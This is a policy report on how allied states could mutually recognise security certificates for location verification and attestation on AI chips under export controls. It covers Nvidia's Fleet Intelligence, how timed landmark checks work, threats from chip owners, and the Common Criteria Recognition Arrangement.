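# Mutual recognition of security certificates for location checks and attestation on AI chips

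## Why one state would rely on another's test of a chip

Under mutual recognition, states agree to accept each other's security certificates without evaluating the product again. Governments have relied on such agreements for more than two decades when buying smart cards, firewalls and other IT products. Allied states could in principle extend the practice to two functions of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Location verification checks whether a chip is in the location given in its export licence. In attestation, a device uses a key built into its hardware to sign a statement about its identity and the software it runs.

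Export controls created the demand for location checks and attestation. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, those restrictions depend on detecting diversion through third countries and provide no way to do so. Replica servers could fool an inspector who visits a data centre. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved filling a site with non-working replicas, bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real machines had gone to China.

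Copying a secret key out of a working chip is much harder than copying a sticker, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest attestation of a powered-on chip as the stronger confirmation. Location verification builds on the same key. In an example from Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted server at a known place signals a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. The delay before the reply arrives limits how far the chip can be from the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, defines the aim as assuring whoever is checking that nobody has manipulated the reported location.

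### Why the vendor's word is not enough

For now, the vendor vouches for its own chips. On 30 November 2026 the chip designer Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to supply location information for US government audits through its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nvidia runs the attestation service that confirms the integrity of those processors. It also runs the servers that time their replies, at least in the design that Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* described in December 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that the company had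 not announced when the requirement would start or exactly how it would verify location during an audit.

The tool may well work, but nobody outside Nvidia can tell, and Nvidia has a large stake in the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. The nonprofit C4ADS linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, and US and Singaporean authorities have spent more than a year investigating it over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the relationship by saying that the company had "counted every one" of the processors. That may be true, but an investigator can do little with his statement. The industry's view of the technology has also changed with circumstances. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,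 chip sales* reports that a group including Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

Exporting and importing states have different reasons to want an outside test. An exporting state worries that someone will fool the location check, so that a chip in Shenzhen passes for one in Kuala Lumpur, while an importing state worries about what else the feature can do. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after claims that the chips could be used to track users or be switched off remotely. Nvidia strongly denied the allegations. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that episode and finds similar unease in countries friendly to the United States. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly because of American control over its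 embedded software.

Two claims need testing. The first is that the chip reports its location and software truthfully, and the second is that the feature reports nothing else and gives outsiders no way in. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat both as open problems in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They want protection against tampering by attackers who may have a state's resources, and safeguards against surveillance of chip owners and leakage of trade secrets. A laboratory could prove the first claim to Washington's satisfaction without giving a buyer's government any evidence for the second. CSIS proposes that NIST, the US standards body, lead an independent review with industry and allies so that policy does not rely on vendor assurances.

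### One certificate, from vendor to government

Certification systems divide the work among five roles. The vendor makes the product and the claims about it. An evaluation laboratory tests those claims. An accreditor checks the laboratory's competence but does not examine the product. A certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. A relying government then decides what the certificate qualifies the product for, such as use on its networks or, for an AI chip, inclusion in an export programme.

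A recent Dutch certificate illustrates the certification process. Sec-certs, a public database of such certificates, lists the product as "Secure Chip CIU9872B_01 V1.1", under smart cards and similar devices. The product is far simpler than an AI chip, but an AI chip would go through the same process. The vendor first writes a security target, the document that sets out what the product protects and against what. It then engages a laboratory, which it normally chooses and pays. The laboratory studies the design, runs tests and tries to break in. The report on the chip by the certification body, TrustCB (2026), has separate headings for independent penetration testing, results reused from earlier evaluations, and the exact configuration tested, which is the only one the certificate covers.

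The laboratory gives its findings to the certification body in an evaluation technical report. On the certificate, TrustCB (2026) affirms that the laboratory's conclusions "are consistent with the evidence adduced", which is a narrow judgment on the laboratory's reasoning. TrustCB adds that the certificate does not endorse the product and carries no warranty from TrustCB or any other organisation that recognises the certificate. The certificate took effect on 6 January 2026 and expires on 6 January 2031.

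A foreign government at the end of this chain usually works from the certificate and a short public report (thirteen pages here), while the vendor, the laboratory and the certification body keep the detailed evidence. A government that relies on the certificate is trusting four organisations it did not choose, and it has no claim against any of them if the chip proves defective.

Other schemes follow much the same order. In the scheme run by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs for the cybersecurity of chip-making equipment, the manufacturer applies to a laboratory for testing and then submits the test report to the certification body.

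### Four forms of acceptance

A state can refuse foreign tests altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, did this for certain chips bound for China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An independent laboratory must check every shipment, though it may do so by sampling. The laboratory must have no stake in the deal beyond its fee, and it must have its headquarters and do the testing in the United States, so a Dutch or Japanese laboratory does not qualify, however good it is. The Bureau can also disqualify any laboratory at any time, for any reason.

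States that want to go further than this have four options, which people often run together.

| Form | What a state agrees to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common standard | To test against the same requirements as others, while still demanding its own certificate | Two states both use the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating IT security, and each sends the product to its own laboratory |
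| Unilateral acceptance | To accept another state's certificate and ask for nothing in return | A European ministry buys only encryption products validated under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules |
| Mutual recognition | To accept the other members' certificates as they accept its own | The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement |
| Jointly run certifier | To share one certifying programme | The United States and Canada together run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which issues FIPS 140 certificates |

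Mutual recognition requires each state to trust the other's laboratories and institutions, as well as agree on a common standard. Two governments can agree on every word of a test and still doubt that the other's laboratory carried it out properly or would have reported a failure. Unilateral acceptance requires the same trust, but the accepting state can stop whenever it likes and has no say in how the tests are done. A joint certifier avoids much of the problem because both governments can see the file, but neither can then issue a certificate alone.

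### What recognition saves and what it costs

Without recognition, a vendor selling into six allied states may face six evaluations of the same chip. Recognition reduces that to one, which saves fees and laboratory time. It also lets a small state use an evaluation that it may lack the staff to carry out.

For AI chips, mutual recognition may matter more for protecting secrets than for saving money. To judge an attestation feature, an evaluator needs to know how the chip stores its key and how the firmware guards it. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI processor at more than $500 million for the 5-nanometre manufacturing generation, with projections above $700 million for later generations, and no company wants to hand the details of such a design to six governments. Each additional copy of the documents increases the risk of theft, which would expose commercial secrets and help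 someone forge the chip's responses.

The drawback of mutual recognition is that every state depends on the weakest evaluator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators in three states miss a certain serious flaw 5%, 5% and 30% of the time. A state with a 5% miss rate runs a 5% risk if it relies on its own laboratory. Once the three states recognise one another's certificates, the vendor can take its chip to the third state, and all three run a 30% risk. If all three tested the chip separately and their errors were independent, they would all miss the flaw only 0.075% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.30). Real errors are not independent, so this figure overstates the benefit of separate testing. Separate testing would still be safer, because recognition removes the second and third tests and lets the vendor choose who does the remaining one.

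This can happen without bad faith. A vendor may pick the third state because certification there is quick or cheap. But determined opponents will try to defeat location verification, and a smuggler who learns what weaknesses a certifier overlooks will know which chips to buy.

A member also accepts certificates for whichever customers the other members take on. For example, sec-certs lists a chip from CEC Huada, a Chinese designer, that received a certificate under the Dutch scheme in May 2024. This is normal, since these schemes evaluate products regardless of who makes them, but a government might want to consider it before promising to accept whatever its partners certify.

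### The states concerned

The AI chip supply chain consists of few companies, and O'Gara and colleagues observe that most of them are in the United States or countries allied with it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A mutual recognition arrangement for chips would therefore need few members to cover most production.

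The United States designs the chips, chiefly through Nvidia and AMD, and writes the export controls. Taiwan fabricates chips through TSMC, which made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS. The Netherlands supplies ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns onto silicon using optics and lasers from Germany. Japan supplies other manufacturing equipment from Tokyo Electron and others. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.

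Only some of these contributions qualify a state to judge a chip. The Dutch government has leverage over the industry because lithography machines are built in the Netherlands, but that gives it no knowledge of Nvidia's firmware. Its certification scheme, described above, is probably more relevant. Taiwan is better placed to compare a finished chip with its design, because the fabrication lines are there. The United States has the most expertise, but it would also have to do the most to show that it is impartial, because it would be certifying its own companies' products for use in its own export controls.

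Among the states that host the chips, Avellar and Grunewald name Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia as places with a high risk of diversion. These governments would have to accept the certificates, but a group of producers could easily leave them out.

### No known scheme as of December 2026

No certification scheme for location verification or attestation on AI chips appears to exist as of December 2026. A web search found none, though it would miss any that a government was preparing in private. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald wrote that the United States had no system for accrediting third-party export auditors, who might carry out such checks. This gap could soon matter more, because the Chip Security Act pending in Congress would require exported AI chips to carry a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism.

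The tests that exist cover other properties. The Bureau of Industry and Security rule asks laboratories to confirm processing performance, memory capacity and bandwidth, but not location or attestation. China has gone further in certifying AI chips as a distinct category. World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the state's evaluation centre for IT security and a second national centre, for secrecy technology, added AI chips to the country's "secure and reliable" assessments. Nine chips passed at Level I, all of Chinese design, including two of Huawei's Ascend processors. DIGITIMES (2026) reports that the results are valid for three years and that the assessments increasingly guide procurement.

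## What a certificate would have to say about location and attestation

A certificate for location checks would have to rest on a claim that a laboratory can test, such as that an owner cannot make a chip of a given model give a false answer about its location. Whether that claim holds depends on how the check works. The certificate could not confirm that a particular chip is in Malaysia, because a laboratory examines only a few samples and cannot know where thousands of other chips of the same model will be next year.

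### How a location check works

Suppose that a chip's export licence names a data centre in Singapore, and that a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place, stands nearby. The chip holds a secret key. The landmark has the matching public key, which lets it recognise the chip's signature but not forge one. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
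2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The chip sends back the signature, and the landmark stops the clock when it arrives.
4. The landmark verifies the signature and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is fresh, the owner cannot replay a recorded answer. Because the answer needs the chip's key, another machine cannot stand in for the chip. The time limits the distance because the signal has to travel out and back at a finite speed:

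distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply that takes 4 milliseconds (ms) puts the chip within 400 km of the landmark (200,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2). Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there takes at least 26 ms over fibre. A smuggler could use a radio or satellite link that is faster than fibre, but this wouldn't hide the distance. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, a 4 ms reply must come from within 600 km, and a reply from Shenzhen would take more than 17 ms.

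Honest replies are slower than these minimums because cables take detours and routers add delay. IAPS proposes correcting for this by having landmarks time one another, since the distances between them are known. Those readings would produce a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay and holds for about 95% of the readings. Each landmark would time the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest reply, and the maximum distances from several landmarks would together define the region where the chip must be. IAPS cites research that located machines over the internet with an accuracy of about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

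Calibration makes the estimate tighter but easier to fool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary internet traffic in the region covers only 100,000 km of map distance per second. Under that calibration, a 26 ms reply would place the chip within 1,300 km of the landmark. An owner in Shenzhen with a private fibre line running straight to Singapore could send that reply from 2,600 km away. Avellar and Grunewald list spare "dark" fibre among the ways to evade a location check, while IAPS considers such attacks costly and likely to leave traces. A certifier would need to know which conversion the landmarks use, because a calibrated bound, unlike one set at the speed of light, can fail against an owner with unusually good cables.

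The server's design matters too. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange alone, so IAPS expects the server's CPU to handle the messages. IAPS warns that the CPU must pass on only what the AI chip has signed. If the CPU could answer timed challenges itself, the landmark would measure the distance to the CPU, and the AI chip could be somewhere else.

### What a timed reply leaves open

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one shows very little about where it is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that the machine's operator can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than physics allows. A 30 ms reply to the Singapore landmark could come from Shenzhen, or from a congested line in the building next door. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near Singapore, but it can't prove that a chip is in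 China. For enforcement, a government would have to require owners to answer quickly and investigate those who don't. IAPS would flag a chip only after a pattern of suspicious readings over hours or days, because networks are sometimes slow for unrelated reasons.

A chip that is switched off cannot answer challenges. Avellar and Grunewald point out that this applies to chips in shipping containers and warehouses, so the method would miss a diversion between export and installation. A government might notice later that the chip had never come online, but only if it knew when the chip was supposed to.

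A location check can distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen much more easily than from Malaysia. A circle of 400 km around Singapore takes in Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, and even a reply in half a millisecond leaves a radius of 50 km, which reaches well into the Malaysian state of Johor. More landmarks make the check more precise. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* located one chip to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and another to within 298 km where the nearest landmark was farther away. Transformer notes that GPS signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. For sites close to a restricted country, IAPS suggests authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, which would require the owner to install an antenna.

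A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore can do work for a customer in Shenzhen. The US Commerce Department deals with this separately. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, rules in force since 19 November 2026 require a licence to ship advanced AI chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies in countries barred from buying them.

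The most serious gap is that the timing locates whatever machine holds the chip's private key, which may not be the chip itself. If an owner copies the key to a cheap server in Singapore, that server can answer within 4 ms while the chip runs in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protection of the private key the main security issue for this kind of check.

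### How attestation works

According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia's attestation starts with a key fused at the factory into each GPU, the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI work. A protected part of the chip, called the root of trust, uses this key to establish the GPU's identity.

A verifier then needs some reason to believe that the key belongs to a genuine GPU, which digital certificates provide. A digital certificate is a short file that one party signs to confirm that a key belongs to a particular device or organisation. It is different from the security certificates that governments recognise. The verifier checks who signed the certificate for the GPU's key, then who certified that signer, and so on until it reaches a certificate from Nvidia that it already trusts. Engineers call this series of certificates a certificate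 chain.

When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) that Nvidia has signed. It also produces and signs measurements, which are short numerical summaries that change if anyone alters the firmware or settings. The verifier compares these measurements with the values Nvidia has published for approved versions.

Passing attestation shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running firmware that Nvidia released, but not that the firmware is secure. If the approved version contained a flaw that let the owner read out the key, every affected GPU would still pass, and location checks on all of them would be worthless. Attestation therefore cannot replace an evaluation, in which a laboratory looks for such flaws.

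### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working system of this kind. The customer installs a small software agent on its servers, which collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates with each firmware build, and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says this happens daily or on demand.

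Nvidia makes the chip, issues its identity, writes its firmware, sets the reference values and checks the attestation results against them. Another company could do the checking, and Intel already runs an attestation service that supports Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs. But any outside verifier would still depend on Nvidia to say which keys are genuine and which firmware is approved.

How the tool establishes location is less clear. Nvidia's May 2026 explanation of Fleet Intelligence for engineers described the attestation in detail but did not mention timing replies or estimating where a GPU is. Tom's Hardware had reported earlier that the software used GPU readings and network delays. Wccftech, citing an Nvidia statement, reported that the result indicates which country a chip is operating in. A laboratory would need far more detail before it could begin an evaluation: the exact exchange of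 messages, the rule for converting delay into distance, and the margin of error.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is a lot for a new product but a small part of the market. O'Gara and colleagues give over 100,000 Nvidia H100s as an example of what a single leading AI developer uses to train its systems. TecnoAndroid adds that the count measures how widely customers have adopted the tool, not how well it works against diversion. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper GPUs, including the H100, but it supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. This gap matters because vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold H100s, according to a New York Times report cited by Transformer.

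Until recently, most customers could choose whether to use Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it could do much against smuggling, because an operator could decline it. The requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 for AI cloud providers outside the United States partly answers that objection, but does not cover other kinds of buyer. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a provider that ignores it. A provider could also enrol most of its GPUs and leave out those it has sold on. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery, which seems wise.

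As of December 2026, nobody outside Nvidia appears to have published an evaluation of Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia has released the agent's source code, so a customer or a foreign government can see what data the agent collects and that it does not change the server's settings. This partly answers an importing state's worry about surveillance. It does much less for an exporting state, because the agent runs on the customer's machines and a dishonest customer could alter it. The signed measurements would survive such tampering, but it is unclear whether the location data would.

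The closest independent work examines confidential computing, the set of features on which Nvidia built its attestation. These features protect a customer's data while a rented machine is processing it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, academic researchers pieced together how Nvidia's version works and tested whether data stayed protected as it moved between the CPU and the GPU. They reported their findings to Nvidia's security team and described the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Their work is useful, but it did not examine where a GPU is located, and they had to reconstruct a design that a certified laboratory would expect Nvidia to provide.

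### The owner as the attacker

Evaluators of most certified security products can assume that the owner will cooperate. A company that buys a firewall, for example, wants it to work and helps protect it from outside attackers by locking the server room and installing updates.

The evaluator of a location check has to assume that the chip's owner may be the attacker. Most owners of AI chips will never try to smuggle one, but the check exists because of those who might. The owner controls the building, the power supply, the server around the chip and the network that carries its replies. It can work on the chip for months without anyone noticing, and can buy spare ones to practise on. Smart cards are a partial precedent, since a cardholder may gain from cracking a card, and laboratories have long tested cards against that threat. But the incentive to attack AI chips is much larger, because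 smuggling a few thousand of them is a business worth many millions of dollars, whereas a successful attack on a bank card usually exposes one account.

Confidential computing covers part of this threat. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as protecting a user's data from the machine's owner or operator, so Nvidia already treats that party as a possible attacker. But the design assumes that the attack comes mostly through software. Citing the same white paper, Tee and Happel (2026) say in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They suggest that such a person might extract the keys with a laser scanning microscope or a focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip's circuits, but they do not report that anyone has done this to an Nvidia GPU. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel,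 Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both anti-tamper hardware and verifying chip location among the field's unsolved problems.

A certificate that said only that a chip "resists key extraction" would be too vague. A government relying on it would want the laboratory to report how much time and money each extraction takes, whether the chip still works afterwards, and whether breaking one chip makes the next one easier. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler who wants to move 1,000 chips has to extract 1,000 keys. That may be unprofitable if each extraction takes weeks in a specialised laboratory, and it certainly will be if extraction destroys the chip, because the smuggler wants a working processor. A software flaw that exposed the key on every chip of a model would be far worse, even if it took longer to find. The Common Criteria method of scoring attacks by time, skill, knowledge,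 access and equipment would capture some of this, though the owner of an AI chip has nearly unlimited time and access.

Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a physical fingerprint instead of the key. When a GPU's parts race to update a shared counter, tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they finish. That order serves as the fingerprint, and a different starting number produces a different one. Before sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many starting numbers, and a landmark could later pick one of those numbers as its challenge. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, they matched a single fingerprint to the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and they made no mistakes when they took the better of two attempts.

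An owner could hide a move by computing the fingerprint faster than the landmark expects. Each fingerprint took about 2.9 seconds to compute, and the landmark has to subtract that time before it can work out the distance. An owner who found a way to run the computation 1% faster would gain 29 ms. At the speed of light in fibre, that is enough to hide a move of 2,900 km, which is farther than from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise this risk and say the method needs much more testing, including attempts to break it. For now, a certifier would probably have to rely on keys.

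Physical checks can catch some of what electronic checks miss. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government pick chips at random and require their owners to ship them to a nearby embassy or consulate within a day or two. If a chip is in Shenzhen, a decoy server with a stolen key can still answer a landmark, but the owner cannot hand over the chip. The owner could send a replica, so the embassy would need staff who can tell it from the real chip.

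### Six parts of one claim

A Common Criteria certificate covers a target of evaluation, which is the exact product and version that the laboratory examined, within a stated boundary. The claim that a chip is where it should be depends on at least six things, only some of which fit inside a single product's boundary.

| Part | What has to be true | Does it fit in a target of evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
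| Key protection | The owner cannot copy the key out of the chip at a worthwhile cost | Yes |
| Signing firmware | The firmware uses the key only for its stated purposes and reveals nothing else | Yes, for the version tested |
| Protocol | The owner cannot replay answers, predict challenges or let another device reply | Yes for the chip's side; the landmark's side needs its own evaluation |
| Landmark network | The servers are where their operator says, in sufficient numbers, and correctly calibrated | Only the server software |
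| Registry | A current record links each chip to its owner and permitted site | Only the database software |
| Operating procedures | Someone runs the checks often enough and follows up silence and slow replies | No |

An evaluation would naturally focus on the chip's key and firmware. A laboratory can study the design, attack samples and report how hard it was to extract the key. It can also address an importing state's concerns by checking whether the firmware accepts hidden commands and whether it sends only what the location check or attestation requires. But firmware changes, and a report on one version proves little about the next. The evaluator would also have to inspect the production process, because the chip's defences can't protect keys that someone copied while the manufacturer was installing them.

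The certificate should state the shortest time in which the chip can sign, which a laboratory can measure on the bench. Few certified products need this figure, but the protocol does because each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the distance bound unless the landmark subtracts it. The landmark can safely subtract only the shortest time that the owner could achieve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chip normally signs in 1 ms but an owner can push it to sign in 0.6 ms. If the landmark subtracts the full millisecond, the chip could be about 40 km farther away than the calculated bound. That hardly matters for distinguishing Singapore from Shenzhen, but it could matter near a border.

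The landmark network is a service that changes from week to week. Avellar and Grunewald put its cost at between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and IAPS suggests renting servers from existing cloud companies. A laboratory could evaluate the software that times the replies, but someone would have to keep confirming that the servers have not moved and that the calibration still matches the network. An attacker who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. IAPS favours a method that still gives the right answer when some landmarks report false measurements. A certifier could check the mathematics of that method, but could not promise that the number of such landmarks will stay below the method's limit.

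A registry has a simpler form of the same weakness, because its entries can be wrong even if its software is flawless. Avellar and Grunewald want the record to include chips that buyers have resold from third countries, but they concede that this would need help from re-exporters and foreign governments that may not give it. An auditor could compare a sample of entries with real chips, but that would check the records only at a particular time, so a five-year product certificate would be unsuitable for it.

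A laboratory can test very little about operating procedures. Someone must decide how often to challenge each chip, how many slow replies to tolerate, and what to do when an owner says that a chip has broken down. IAPS would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning. If nobody follows up on those reports, a smuggler can report a chip as scrapped and ship it to Shenzhen.

A certificate that a laboratory could honestly support might therefore make roughly the following claims about a named GPU model with a named firmware version. The chip signs a landmark's challenge only with its own individual key, and it cannot do so in less than a stated time. Extracting the key takes at least a stated effort for each chip. The location feature sends out only the information on a stated list. A laboratory can test each of these claims, and a foreign government could accept the results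 without repeating the work. To conclude that a particular chip was in Singapore last Tuesday, that government would also need to trust whoever runs the landmarks, keeps the registry and investigates the chips that fail to answer.

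## How the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement works

The Common Criteria gives vendors a standard form for making security claims about an IT product and laboratories a method for testing those claims. ISO/IEC publishes it as an international standard that covers hardware, firmware and software, so an AI chip and its firmware would qualify. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, considers it particularly effective for certifying chips and smart cards. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) is an agreement under which government agencies in 36 countries accept the resulting certificates, but only up to a set level of testing. That level is low for most products and would exclude much of the testing that a location check needs.

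### From requirements to a listed certificate

An evaluation often starts from a protection profile, a reusable list of security requirements for one type of product. The profile describes the threats and the assumptions made about the product's surroundings. It then sets functional requirements, which cover what the product must do, and assurance requirements, which cover how closely a laboratory must examine it. A ministry buying firewalls can ask for any product that meets the firewall profile and compare the offers on equal terms.

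A profile's assumptions need as much care as its requirements. A profile for routers can reasonably include the assumption that the router sits in a locked room. If a location-verification profile included the same assumption, the laboratory would have no reason to test physical attacks by the owner, and a chip vulnerable to them could still earn a valid certificate.

A location-verification profile might include requirements like these (the wording is illustrative):

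| Requirement | How a laboratory could test it |
|---|---|
| The chip uses its location key only to sign location challenges | Send malformed challenges, and try to obtain a signature through every other command the firmware accepts |
| The chip cannot return a signed reply in less than a stated time | Time many replies while raising the clock speed and varying the voltage and temperature |
| The location feature sends out only the items on a published list | Record everything the feature sends, try undocumented commands, and compare the firmware with its design documents |

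The standard includes a catalogue of ready-made functional requirements, and its entry on cryptographic operations could be adapted for the first of these. The second would probably have to be written from scratch, which the standard allows.

The vendor then writes the security target for its own product, filling in whatever the profile left open, such as the minimum signing time. A vendor can also write a security target without a profile, but this affects how much of the certificate other states will recognise.

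The laboratory first checks the security target, since it cannot test a vague or contradictory claim. It then repeats some of the vendor's tests, runs its own and tries to break in. The depth of the evaluation depends on the evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7. According to the Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme, a higher level means more extensive verification but not necessarily better security.

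The difference between EAL 2 and EAL 4 is important for AI chips. At EAL 2, the laboratory works from a description of the product's interfaces and basic design, and tests whether the product resists attackers with "basic" attack potential on the Common Criteria's scale. At EAL 3, the laboratory also evaluates the security of the vendor's development site. At EAL 4, it also examines source code or detailed hardware designs, and assumes a somewhat stronger attacker.

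After the certification body approves the laboratory's report and issues the certificate, the product goes on the international list. Since June 2019, certificates have moved to an archive after five years unless the certification body extends them, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*.

Some certificates expire sooner than others. The sec-certs database *Common Criteria*, which held 6,995 records in 2026, includes a two-year US certificate for Juniper network software that took effect on 1 June 2026. A French smart-card certificate from the same day runs for five years. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* advises buyers to obtain the vendor's certificate and check it against the international list. To learn what the laboratory examined, buyers need to read the security target and the certification report.

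### What members recognise

Members ratified the current arrangement on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office. Some members, called "certificate authorising" participants, issue certificates and accept those of others. "Certificate consuming" participants only accept certificates and do not need laboratories or a certification body of their own.

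Article 2 sets the scope. A product certificate qualifies in one of two ways:

- The product strictly follows a collaborative protection profile (cPP), which governments and industry write together in an international group that the CCRA's management committee has endorsed.
- The evaluation covers requirements up to EAL 2, to which the vendor may add flaw remediation.

Flaw remediation means the vendor's procedures for receiving reports of flaws, correcting them and informing customers. These procedures would be useful for AI chips, whose firmware changes often. But a laboratory can only check that they exist and appear to work. It cannot know how the vendor will handle a serious flaw three years later.

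Laboratories can still evaluate a product at a higher level, but the other members need not recognise the extra work. If a certificate is for EAL 3 or above and the product follows no collaborative profile, Common Criteria Portal says members should treat it as EAL 2. Suppose a Dutch laboratory evaluates an AI chip at EAL 5 and spends months trying to extract its key. Under the CCRA, Japan would be expected to recognise only the EAL 2 part of that work. Japanese officials could read the public report and choose to rely on the rest. A smaller group of European states recognises higher levels under a separate agreement.

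EAL 2 is a poor fit for location verification because a chip's owner can have far more than basic attack potential. An EAL 2 evaluation also does not require the laboratory to inspect the security of the site where the manufacturer installs the keys. A collaborative profile is therefore the only way to get all CCRA members to recognise the evaluation that an AI chip needs.

### Legal force

The CCRA is an arrangement between government agencies, not a treaty. In the original *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), participants "plan to recognise" one another's certificates, and the 2014 revision kept that phrase. In 2000 the National Security Agency and NIST took part for the United States, and the finance ministry for Finland.

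Under Article 18 of the 2000 text, the arrangement has no binding effect in national or international law, and members agree not to try to enforce it in court. The arrangement also gives no rights to a vendor whose certificate a member refuses. Members should settle disputes by negotiation, but if that fails, any of them may stop recognising the certificates in question. A member can leave by notifying the others in writing. It can also decline a certificate if the certificate conflicts with its own law or if classified information is at stake.

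For AI chips, the agency that recognises a certificate may not be the one that controls exports, which could be a problem. The American scheme belongs to the Department of Defense, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports. The CCRA's stated purpose is to let governments buy or use certified products without further evaluation, which is a separate decision from licensing exports. Members also recognise certificates only in accordance with their own laws and regulations. The Bureau's requirement that laboratories testing certain China-bound chips be headquartered in the United States would therefore still apply, whatever certificates the American scheme had recognised.

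A binding treaty would give vendors more certainty, but governments might be less willing to sign one. The CCRA has grown from 13 countries in May 2000 to 36 in 2025 despite its loose terms. For a chip arrangement, a right to leave quickly might be an advantage, because a member would want to stop accepting a partner's certificates at once if it discovered that the partner's certifier had been careless or dishonest.

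### Admission and mutual checks

Under the 2000 text, a new member needs the consent of every existing participant. To issue certificates, a state's certification body must also pass an assessment that includes shadow certification, in which experts from existing members observe the body doing real certification work. All participants must then agree that the body is competent.

A country can take years to move from accepting certificates to issuing them. Poland joined as an accepting member in December 2018 and became an issuing member in February 2023, according to Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. A country that wanted to certify AI chips but had no certification body would probably need to start well before the first chip was ready for testing.

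Admission seems to apply to the certification body as a whole, which would matter for products as unusual as AI chips. A body might prove its competence on smart cards or firewalls and later certify a location check, even if the other members had never seen it evaluate one. They would still be expected to recognise that certificate up to the usual limit.

After admission, members assess one another's certification bodies at least every five years. The 2000 text calls these assessments voluntary. They cover the body and its procedures but do not repeat the evaluation of each product. Each certification body is responsible for supervising its own laboratories, including their impartiality and how consistently they apply the criteria. Members should also tell each other promptly about changes that might affect their ability to meet the conditions.

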